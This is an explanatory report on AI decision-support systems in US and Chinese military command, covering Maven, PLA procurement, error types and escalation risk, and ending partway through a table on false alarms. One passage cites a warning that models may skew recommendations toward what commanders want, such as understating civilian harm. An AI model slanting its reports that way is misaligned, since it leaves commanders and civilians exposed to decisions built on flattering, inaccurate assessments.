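# AI in Military Command: Human Error and the Risk of Escalation Between the United States and China

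## What AI does in military command, and what error and escalation mean

Military command means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do about it and getting forces to do it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage. An AI-enabled command system is software that uses AI to help commanders understand a situation, choose targets, plan operations or direct forces. The United States and China are both building such systems. Supporters expect them to reduce human error and make better use of scarce forces. Critics fear that they could help cause a war in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states.

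Most of this software is decision support, which gives assessments or recommendations while a person keeps the formal decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of these systems. They take in varied data, generate information suited to a particular user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, give different headquarters a common picture, and connect to existing older systems. The output depends on the user. An air defender gets a list of objects that might be threats and the units that could intercept them. A logistics planner learns which units will probably run short of ammunition first. A combatant commander, the officer in charge of all US forces in a region, gets a notice that the adversary is behaving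 unusually, with an estimate of the risk and suggestions for deterring it. Unlike a count of tanks, that notice involves a judgement about another government's intentions.

### One decision, from sensor to order

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a US headquarters in the Pacific is watching the Chinese coast, and a satellite photographs a row of large vehicles under camouflage netting. The headquarters staff have to work out what the vehicles are and whether to respond.

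The photograph arrives along with radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic, drone video and position reports from friendly units. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that Maven, the best-known American system, takes in more than 179 data feeds. No staff could read all of that, so software sorts the material, matches items that concern the same place and time, and updates the result. People still set the sensors' priorities, and later steps cannot make up for what the sensors did not record because they were pointed elsewhere.

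An image-recognition model then compares the vehicles with the labelled pictures it learned from and returns a label and a score, perhaps "missile launcher, 0.87". The score reflects resemblance to the training pictures, so it does not guarantee that 87 out of 100 such objects are launchers, and a good decoy may score as high as a real one. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) also notes, under "context shifts", that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A human analyst checks the label against other images and asks questions outside the model's task, such as why an army that knows the satellite's timetable left the vehicles in view.

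The next step is fusion, which combines different kinds of evidence about the same thing. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which the software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual military movement nearby. It then gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with sources, confidence levels and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Language models have made this step much faster, since they can summarise reports and answer questions about them in ordinary prose. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. But Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* points out that language models are less transparent than the older image-recognition tools and more prone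 to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Analysts are supposed to check the summaries against the original reports, and Manson thinks the pace is gradually making them less able to do so.

The staff now has to judge the threat and prepare courses of action, which are complete options for what the force could do next. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, an officer picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the officer asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast, so the system recalculates the likely civilian harm. The officer, a military lawyer and the commander then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target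 options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool meant to do this kind of work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own.

Computers can answer some of the staff's questions better than others. Software can calculate whether a missile will reach a ship because the answer follows from physics. It has no comparable model for whether Beijing will back down, and CSET treats the uncertainty in "What will the enemy do?" as impossible to remove fully. Staff members also supply the political limits and the commander's purpose. A system that offers four ways to hit the vehicles but no option to wait has shaped the decision before the commander sees it.

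Commanders can carry out an option only if they have the aircraft, fuel and ammunition for it. The American process for planning daily air operations takes 72 hours, during which planners choose targets, match weapons to them, assign aircraft and publish the schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could make this much faster, and could do similar work for ammunition deliveries to artillery units. The US military developed an AI tool for planning the transport of people and supplies as far back as the late 1980s, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The main obstacle now is that much of the necessary data sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units.

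Finally, the commander approves an option, rejects them all, or asks for more information. Software can then write the orders in the correct format and send them to the units, whose reports inform the next round of decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions", US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, according to CNN. He may well be right about who gives the final approval. But CNN also found that although the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, it sets no explicit limits on where a military may use AI in the steps leading up to them.

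### Decision support, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Public debate about military AI often concerns "killer robots", which are different from the software described above. The main American policy on them is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Other weapons fall between the two because they can act alone, but an operator watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, as arguably an early case of full autonomy. The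 article also shows that the line between categories can be unclear. If an officer sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to software that recommends targets or plans. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a presumption that such tools leave human judgment intact because a person makes the final call. The gap is wide, since a military could fight a whole war without autonomous weapons while software picked every candidate target. The directive's scope may change, because the White House ordered a review of it in 2026 and a House bill would extend it to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*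 reported.

Nuclear command is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, together with the warning sensors, communications and procedures that support it. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. He worries more about its indirect influence. An AI-written assessment of conventional forces can be passed upward and influence what a president believes about a nuclear threat, and the president may not know that AI had any part in it.

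The vehicles under the netting show how short that route can be. Some Chinese missiles, including the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Conventional and nuclear forces may also share sensors, communications or command posts, which specialists call entanglement. An American officer might approve a strike on a target labeled conventional on the screen and unknowingly hit part of China's nuclear force.

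### Kinds of command error

"Human error" covers several different failures, and AI does not affect them all in the same way. The examples below are invented.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example in a Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Someone takes one object for another | A crew takes a fishing boat for a naval vessel |
| Outdated data | A fact was true once and no longer is | A target list shows a barracks that has since become a clinic |
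| Missed warning | Real preparations go unnoticed | Landing craft load at night under cloud, and nobody sees them |
| False alarm | A warning concerns a threat that does not exist | Software reads a radar fault as a missile launch |
| Misread intentions | The facts are right and the purpose is wrong | Washington takes an exercise for the start of an invasion |
| Flawed plan | The chosen option cannot work, or has costs nobody weighed | A strike plan uses up the available missiles in two days |

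The case for AI looks strongest for identifying objects, at the top of the table. This task has many past examples to learn from, and the answers can usually be checked. The Belfer Center's study group thought AI could lower the rate of misidentification. The case looks weakest for judging intentions. Wars between major powers are rare, so AI has few examples to learn from, and both sides try to deceive.

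Improving one row can worsen another. In a made-up example, a warning system scores 1,000 ship movements, ten of which are real preparations for an attack. At a strict alarm setting, it catches six of the ten and raises five false alarms. At a looser setting, it catches nine and raises sixty false alarms. Any imperfect detector involves this kind of trade-off. A better model improves both figures, but someone still has to choose the setting, and a headquarters that fears a surprise attack will probably choose the looser one.

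Speed can likewise reduce errors or spread them. A system that refreshes its data every hour will catch the barracks that became a clinic, provided somebody recorded the change. If nobody did, the system passes the old entry along faster and to more people. Human analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model that serves every headquarters can make the same mistake in all of them at once. An enemy can also cause errors by feeding false signals to the sensors or tampering with the training data. CSET researchers have described the resulting dilemma for leaders, who turn to AI to reduce uncertainty but then face a new uncertainty about whether the AI works.

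Errors of this kind can have effects well beyond the strike site. A Pentagon targeting manual, publicized in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), warned that careless target checking could, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. One side may therefore cross a threshold that only the other recognizes. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

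In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line. For example, China might seize one of Taiwan's outlying islands to force concessions, accepting that Washington will treat this as a serious step.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intended act, but the side that acts does not foresee how it will affect the other. The strike on the vehicles under the netting would be an example if American officers meant only to protect their ships but Beijing concluded that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Something similar happened in 1950, when Chinese troops entered the Korean War after US-led United Nations forces pushed into North Korea. Before the advance, American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but the signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed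 them.

Accidental escalation starts with an error or malfunction that no leader intended. For example, a Taiwanese missile crew might shoot down a Chinese patrol aircraft because the crew's software mislabelled it as an incoming missile.

Each type calls for a different remedy. Threats may deter a deliberate act, but they don't help the other side see a line it might cross, which takes explanation, or fix a faulty sensor, which takes engineering and discipline. Real crises also mix the types. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain deliberately bombed Berlin in response, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months. An AI false alarm would most likely do its harm in the same way, by giving leaders a wrong reason for a deliberate decision. CSET's researchers add that AI could lead to escalation without producing any wrong output. A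 government might discover that an enemy has tampered with one of its AI systems, stop trusting the forces that depend on it, and escalate while it still can.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, observed that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This record offers some reassurance that software or junior officers won't start a war on their own, but much less that leaders won't authorise one because their information is wrong.

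### Why the United States and China, and what is in dispute

Using the same software in a confrontation between the United States and China raises the question of nuclear war, in addition to the questions about civilians and law that arise in a war against a weak opponent. The two countries' ships and aircraft meet regularly in the South China Sea and around Taiwan, where Chinese crews intercept foreign patrols at close range, so there are many occasions for a mistake. The channels for clearing up a mistake are also unreliable. Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two governments did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

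One claim about AI in military command is that it will reduce errors and improve the use of forces through clearer identification, fresher data, and plans that account for fuel and ammunition. The opposing claim is that it will make escalation faster and harder to stop. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported one form of that worry from a hearing in Washington. The Belfer Center's group accepted much of the first claim but also feared unintended engagements that leave diplomats too little time.

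AI can lower the error rate in targeting and still increase the total number of errors. Maven went from producing 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. If, for illustration, the share of wrong targets fell from 10% to 4% over the same period, each target would be more trustworthy, but the number of wrong ones would still double, from 100 a day to 200.

AI can raise the risk of escalation even when it makes no errors. Shanahan considers AI that could reliably find mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, the weapons a country counts on to survive a first strike and hit back. A country facing such a system would have reason to fear losing those weapons, and so to use them early. That would damage crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Better information can also lower the risk, when it shows nervous commanders that the vehicles on the coast are there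 for an exercise.

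## What the American and Chinese militaries are building, and why

Most of what outsiders know about either military's command software comes from strategy memos, contracts, tenders and official newspapers. A memo is good evidence of what a leader ordered, and a contract of what the government agreed to pay for. A tender, or public request for bids, shows what a unit wanted, though the unit may never have received it. An official newspaper shows what its owners are willing to print. These sources show a good deal about priorities and spending but almost nothing about how often a system is wrong, and they often leave it unclear whether a Chinese system exists at all.

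### Maven and the American network

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to spare people from watching surveillance video all day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a public demonstration in March 2026 that when people stare at a screen for 16 hours "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). He was demonstrating Palantir's Maven Smart System, which now handles most of the steps from sensor to order. An operator clicks on an object on a shared map and turns it into a "detection", which goes into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps staff work out which aircraft or other asset should carry out the strike. The operator picks an option and sends it on without leaving the program. Stanley said decision-makers previously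 had to look at eight or nine separate systems every day.

DefenseScoop credits Maven with cutting the time from sensor to shooter from hours to minutes or less. The claim may well be right, but a demonstration by the program's own sponsor is weak evidence for it, and a former senior defense official called Stanley's video an "extended Palantir commercial".

The evidence that the Pentagon has adopted Maven is firmer. In May 2024 it signed a five-year, $480 million contract for the system, at first for five commands, including Indo-Pacific Command, which would run an American war over Taiwan. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported, and the system was also supporting the war against Iran.

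On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives Maven its own budget line. Emelia Probasco of CSET said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that it also means the armed services should start organizing training and maintenance. She said there had been no formalized training until then, and that Maven grew so fast partly because it had so little structure. The US military thus put the system into every regional headquarters before turning to standard training. Northern Command said in the spring that it expected no disruption from the change. Indo-Pacific Command declined to comment, and the Pentagon cited operational security.

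Feinberg's memo also tied Maven to a larger plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It is meant to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services and of allies, so that a ship could act on what an Army radar has detected. CJADC2 is a concept that no single product delivers. Feinberg wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be its "cornerstone", and he asked for a plan to speed it up, including the option of moving Maven permanently into a CJADC2 office. In April the Pentagon would not say whether Maven would become CJADC2's centerpiece.

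The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought it mattered a great deal whether a platform only shows everyone the same map or is also used by commanders to direct forces. The official warned that Maven could drift from the first role into the second, with staff "doing targeting off of it" where they had previously handed its suggestions to people for review. This could happen without a change in the law or the announcement of a new weapon.

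Maven is strongest on targets, and Thunderforge was meant to help with higher-level campaign plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 with Scale AI as lead contractor. AI agents would help staff to draft plans, simulate them and allocate resources across a theater, starting at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The announcement is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in 2025, but not of whether either headquarters now plans with the tool.

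### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its wider aims in a memo Hegseth issued on January 9. The memo, which officials usually call the AI Acceleration Strategy, orders seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to a military user within six months.

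Several of the seven projects concern command. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models at all levels of classification. That platform had already opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, to mixed reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth did not explain how the results would be interpreted. In a crisis with China, they would consist of Beijing's reactions,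 which are among the hardest things for software to interpret.

Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend. He wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which gives testers less than a month per model. An officer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may also soon be working with a different one.

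Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Two months later, Feinberg promised that Maven's new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". A program manager could cite either instruction, but the incentives favor following Hegseth's, since future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission impact, and the monthly reports are to track speed of deployment. Hegseth did ask for benchmarks of "objectivity", by which he meant truthful answers without ideological tuning, but he named no measure of wrong targets or false alarms. A tool that staff officers use every day could therefore score very well even if it badly misled them twice a year.

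By September 2026, the US government was using AI widely but inconsistently. Several US officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

### "Intelligentized warfare" and the command brain

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three stages: mechanization, "informatization" (networks and data), and "intelligentization" (AI). PLA writers expect the last stage to change command as well as weapons. In Iida's (2022) account of the debate, they foresee "intelligentized warfare" in which officers and AI would routinely make decisions together, each compensating for the other's weaknesses. According to Kania (2025), the PLA spent decades borrowing theories of command from the United States and other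 NATO militaries to catch up with them, and it now sees AI in command decisions as a chance to challenge their dominance.

Chinese strategists call the most ambitious version a "command brain", which they still only hope to build. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes a plan to build better simulations first, which would train officers who have never fought and produce data for an "eventual" command brain. The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, released on December 23, 2025, assesses that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities that intelligentized warfare would require, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. The report says, though, that China kept investing in AI for "decision-making assistance" throughout 2024.

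For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the tenders with a language model, then read a large subset themselves and checked the relevant ones against the Chinese. Some PLA units wanted software that would crawl the web for news, social media and business data, display major world events on a map and predict "the future direction of such events". Others wanted AI to help operational-level commanders plan a response to such events. One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting tenders were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, with a notable interest in American submarines.

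The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments and prototypes. The collection leaves out anything classified. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type because many were too vague to sort, and other researchers can't easily check the originals, which are no longer online. The tenders are therefore strong evidence that the PLA wants decision software at every level, from world politics down to a single target, but only weakly indicate what software any Chinese headquarters uses.

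The same caution applies to the reported use of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation that drew on PLA purchasing records. In January 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought servers able to run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. A later notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, and one from October 2024 had called for models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on a military office network. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but the records show that it was at least preparing hardware to run language models in a command system, which is a more serious use than a training range.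 A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University went a little further and developed "Aiwu LLM+", which combines a language model with other data analysis for planning tasks inside command systems, Defense One (2025) reported.

Chinese companies make much bolder claims than the procurement records support. During the war in Iran, the Hangzhou firm MizarVision published detailed tracking of American carriers and aircraft. It also said it had followed the US buildup before the capture of Venezuela's president "months in advance". But analysts pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* that the operation appeared to catch Beijing itself off guard.

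### The "five incapables"

Every military wants faster staff work. The PLA has a further reason to want AI in command, because its own press has said for years that some of its commanders lack basic skills. In 2015 Chinese military media began to use the slogan "five incapables" (五个不会) for these failings. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer who reads the PLA's publications closely, explained the slogan to a congressional commission in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (2019). According to Blasko, these commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what higher authorities intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

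The table pairs each failing with the most closely related software in the tenders described above. These pairings are inferences, since the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe do not mention the slogan.

| What "some" commanders cannot do | Nearest software the PLA has sought |
|---|---|
| Judge the situation | Live displays of world events, with predictions |
| Understand the intentions of higher authorities | No close match |
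| Make operational decisions | Planning aids for operational-level commanders |
| Deploy troops | Simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft |
| Deal with unexpected situations | No close match; forecasts help least with events unlike past ones |

Blasko thinks the slogan is real self-criticism. The harshest phrases rarely appear in English, and he reads them as the PLA "talking to itself" to push units to improve, not as an attempt to deceive foreigners. But they do invite exaggeration. Once commanders understood that superiors rewarded the discovery of problems, some units staged a "problem show", rediscovering old faults to look diligent. The criticism is also imprecise, since "some" commanders could mean a tenth of them or most of them. A report covered by the Taipei Times (2023) still listed the phrase among that year's PLA slogans.

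The underlying problem is that the PLA lacks combat experience. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. General Zhang Youxia complained in 2009 that the PLA had not seen combat for many years and that the gap with foreign militaries was growing "day by day". In January 2026 the defense ministry announced that Zhang, by then the PLA's top general, was under investigation, along with the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, normally has seven members. When Lim wrote in August, it had two, Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector.

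Decision software would appeal to a leader in that position. It could give an inexperienced officer an assessment and plans to choose from, and give Beijing a view of the battlefield that does not depend on that officer's reports. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for a weak officer corps. NBR adds that if corruption persists at high rank, leaders may also turn to AI in command as protection against disloyalty.

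### Doubts in the PLA's own press

Chinese military writers say publicly that machines should not replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, for set phrases about AI and command. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share stating this grew from a little under 5% to about 6%. The writers argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes an article from December 31, 2024, that adds the practical objection that AI works within limits its programmers set in advance and that its responses often lack originality.

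Lim treats this as a reason to doubt that the PLA accepts AI as a substitute for weak officers, arguing that *PLA Daily* has consistently rejected the idea. But the purchasing records and the newspaper may both be accurate. A commander can make the final decision, as *PLA Daily* insists, and still rely on software for the judgment behind it. An officer who cannot judge a situation is also less able to notice when the software has misjudged it.

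PLA writers also discuss problems with data at length. Lim found some 340 articles linking AI to data quality. One danger they describe is a model that directs fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed. Another is a system with "high score, low ability", which does well in evaluation only because the examples were narrow. The PLA has little combat data of its own, so it must rely heavily on exercises and simulations. Exercise results can be false, and at the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued rules against "fabricated training results".

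No article Lim found points out that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report whatever pleases, and that their reports may then feed the software. Lim leaves open why. Perhaps nobody has thought of it, but more likely nobody can print it. He limits the argument to software that depends on officers' honesty, such as tools Beijing uses to judge which brigades are ready to fight, and excludes models that look for ships in satellite images.

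Fear of losing Party control is harder to document. NBR lists "political risk" among the obstacles that Chinese experts see to AI in command, along with bias, unreliability and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent. In Lim's collection, however, writers defend human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. The subject may be delicate because a political commissar shares command with the PLA's military commander. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) says this arrangement reassures the Party but could slow decisions in combat. Software that produces a plan in minutes saves less time if two officers then have to agree on it. Letting the commander decide alone would save more time, but it would remove a check that helps keep the Party in control.

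### China's 2021 warning

Beijing also set out its concerns in a December 2021 position paper on regulating the military uses of AI. The risks it names include "strategic miscalculation", damage to mutual trust and the "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Western critics of military AI describe the same dangers.

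The paper shows that the Chinese government knew of the escalation argument and was willing to make it publicly. It is poor evidence of restraint, since the PLA issued thousands of AI tenders in the two years from January 2023, and governments write such papers partly to influence their rivals. Beijing's awareness may still be useful in talks about safeguards, because American diplomats would not have to persuade it that the problem exists.

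### How the reasons differ

American officials mostly argue that there is too much data for people to read, that decisions take too long, and that the United States must not fall behind in case it must one day fight China. Hegseth also counts on operational data from two decades of war, which the PLA lacks and "no other military can replicate". Chinese sources also cite the need for speed, but they add a shortage of commanders whom the leadership trusts to fight well. The contrast is imperfect, since Stanley's case for Maven began with tired and distracted Americans, and the PLA's interest in tracking submarines has more to do with the US Navy than with its own officers.

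The two approaches could also fail in different ways. The United States is giving AI tools to millions of people under uneven rules, so a bad report could enter the system almost anywhere, though many people might also catch it. China's leaders seem drawn to software that would strengthen central control. If the information it gives them is wrong, fewer people will be able to tell, and some of those may be afraid to say so.

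## The argument that AI reduces error and allocates forces better

The argument for AI in command begins with the mistakes people make without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Large staffs and elaborate checks prevented neither. To be worth having, the software has to perform better than headquarters like those, but it does not have to be perfect. Even ARI, an advocacy group alarmed by the spread of autonomous targeting, concedes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for military AI, because no human team can process information at the same speed and scale.

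### Tired analysts, old lists and first ideas

Software does not get tired. It analyzes the ten-thousandth satellite image the same way as the first, and it can go through material that a staff would never reach. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools help his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In the best-known example of labor saved, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. That comparison covers only staff size, so it does not show whether the 20 made fewer mistakes. They can still get tired. If their job shrinks to watching displays, their attention may wane, as *From Reliability to Fit* warns, and they may lose the skills they need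 to catch a bad output.

Errors caused by outdated records may be the easiest to remove. Security rules and poor connections often force different headquarters to work on separate copies of the spreadsheets and slides that hold their target lists. If a building is moved from the target list to the no-strike list (places that forces must not attack) because of new intelligence, a planner with last night's copy can still send an aircraft to bomb it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think a single shared record, updated continuously, would end this kind of mistake. They are probably right regardless of how capable AI is, since most of the improvement would come from having a good database.

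Software can also apply one standard to every case. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College point out in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* (2024) that experts who assess the same data twice often reach different conclusions. The article relies heavily on the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared the predictions of clinical psychologists and other professionals with those of statistical methods, some very crude. The statistical methods consistently matched or beat the experts.

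Another psychologist, Gary Klein, found that experienced firefighters size up a fire by matching it with fires they remember, and that the best are extremely good at it. According to Daniel Kahneman, such intuition deserves trust only where the environment is predictable and the expert has practiced repeatedly with prompt, clear feedback. War seldom meets those conditions, so Hill and Gerras see no reason to assume that a general's intuition will always beat a machine.

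But the same conditions make the machine hard to build, because crises between nuclear powers are too rare to give a statistical method much to learn from. Hill and Gerras answer that newer AI can learn a task from a handful of examples, and that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them, which officers in combat often cannot. That works for tasks where somebody eventually finds out the right answer, but after a crisis that ends peacefully, often nobody learns whether the other side was about to attack.

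Klein's firefighters considered one option at a time and looked for another only if the first failed on closer inspection. A commander who works this way may never see a better plan. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists tools within Maven for creating, testing and ranking them. A staff that quickly develops several options can compare them with the commander's preferred plan. However, software output, like a junior officer's advice, can be skewed toward what the commander wants to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that models may skew their output this way, for instance by understating expected civilian harm. A commander who wants to be challenged may have to instruct the system to argue against the preferred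 plan.

Some proponents want AI to warn forces when a strike could harm civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, ask how the technology could protect civilians. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, also from CNA, draws on more than 2,000 real incidents over 20 years of operations. Forces can fixate on a target and miss people who wander into the area, so CNA suggests software that monitors the surroundings and raises an alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool Palantir already offers the US Air Force, which searches documents and other unsorted data for signs of civilians near a target. A proposal and a product demonstration do not show that fewer civilians will die. The idea is still attractive because a false alarm only delays a strike, while a missed warning may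 lead to civilian deaths.

### If people are too slow

Other proponents argue that war is becoming too fast for human decision-making. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that AI will control at least the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. He imagines a battle that no staff could follow, in which thousands of drone swarms attack at once while software agents fight over each side's networks. Commanders would give their direction beforehand, in a statement of intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages.

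In a second essay, Hill and Gerras reach a similar conclusion by considering what officers do when a machine produces decisions for them faster than they can make them. They expect officers to improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without checking, or quietly changing the settings so that fewer cases need approval. One user of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Hill and Gerras take this as a reason to let machines decide, but it is equally a reason to doubt that giving final approval keeps a person in control. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the US National Defense University, proposes a middle course in which people set the machine's limits and supervise it from outside the decision cycle.

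How much of this applies to a US-China crisis depends on how much time there is. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, and since the 1980s the US military has had air defenses that can fire automatically once an operator turns that mode on. The officers watching the vehicles under the netting have hours or days. In a planned air campaign, most of the delay comes from the 72-hour planning cycle and very little from approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that a staff could use the time saved by faster software to review plans and explore alternatives.

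Lacey wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alerts have brought the world to the brink of nuclear war before. But he also wants machines to defend without permission once an enemy attacks. The machines would have to recognize that an attack had begun. Attacks by one nuclear power on another are extremely rare, and even a very good detector does badly with rare events.

### One ship in 10,000

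The number of false alarms a threat detector raises depends mostly on how many harmless things it examines, yet people often judge detectors by the percentage of real threats they catch.

Suppose a navy is looking for ships that secretly carry nuclear components, and one ship in 10,000 does. That is the base rate, meaning how common such ships are before anyone considers evidence about a particular one. Human analysts catch 90% of the ships that carry components and wrongly flag 5% of those that don't, while an AI system catches 99% and wrongly flags 1%. These rates are made up and favor the AI on both counts.

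| Who screens | Ships screened | Guilty ships | Expected hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | about 500 | 99.8% |
| AI | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 | about 100 | 99% |
| AI, wider search | 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | about 1,000 | 99% |

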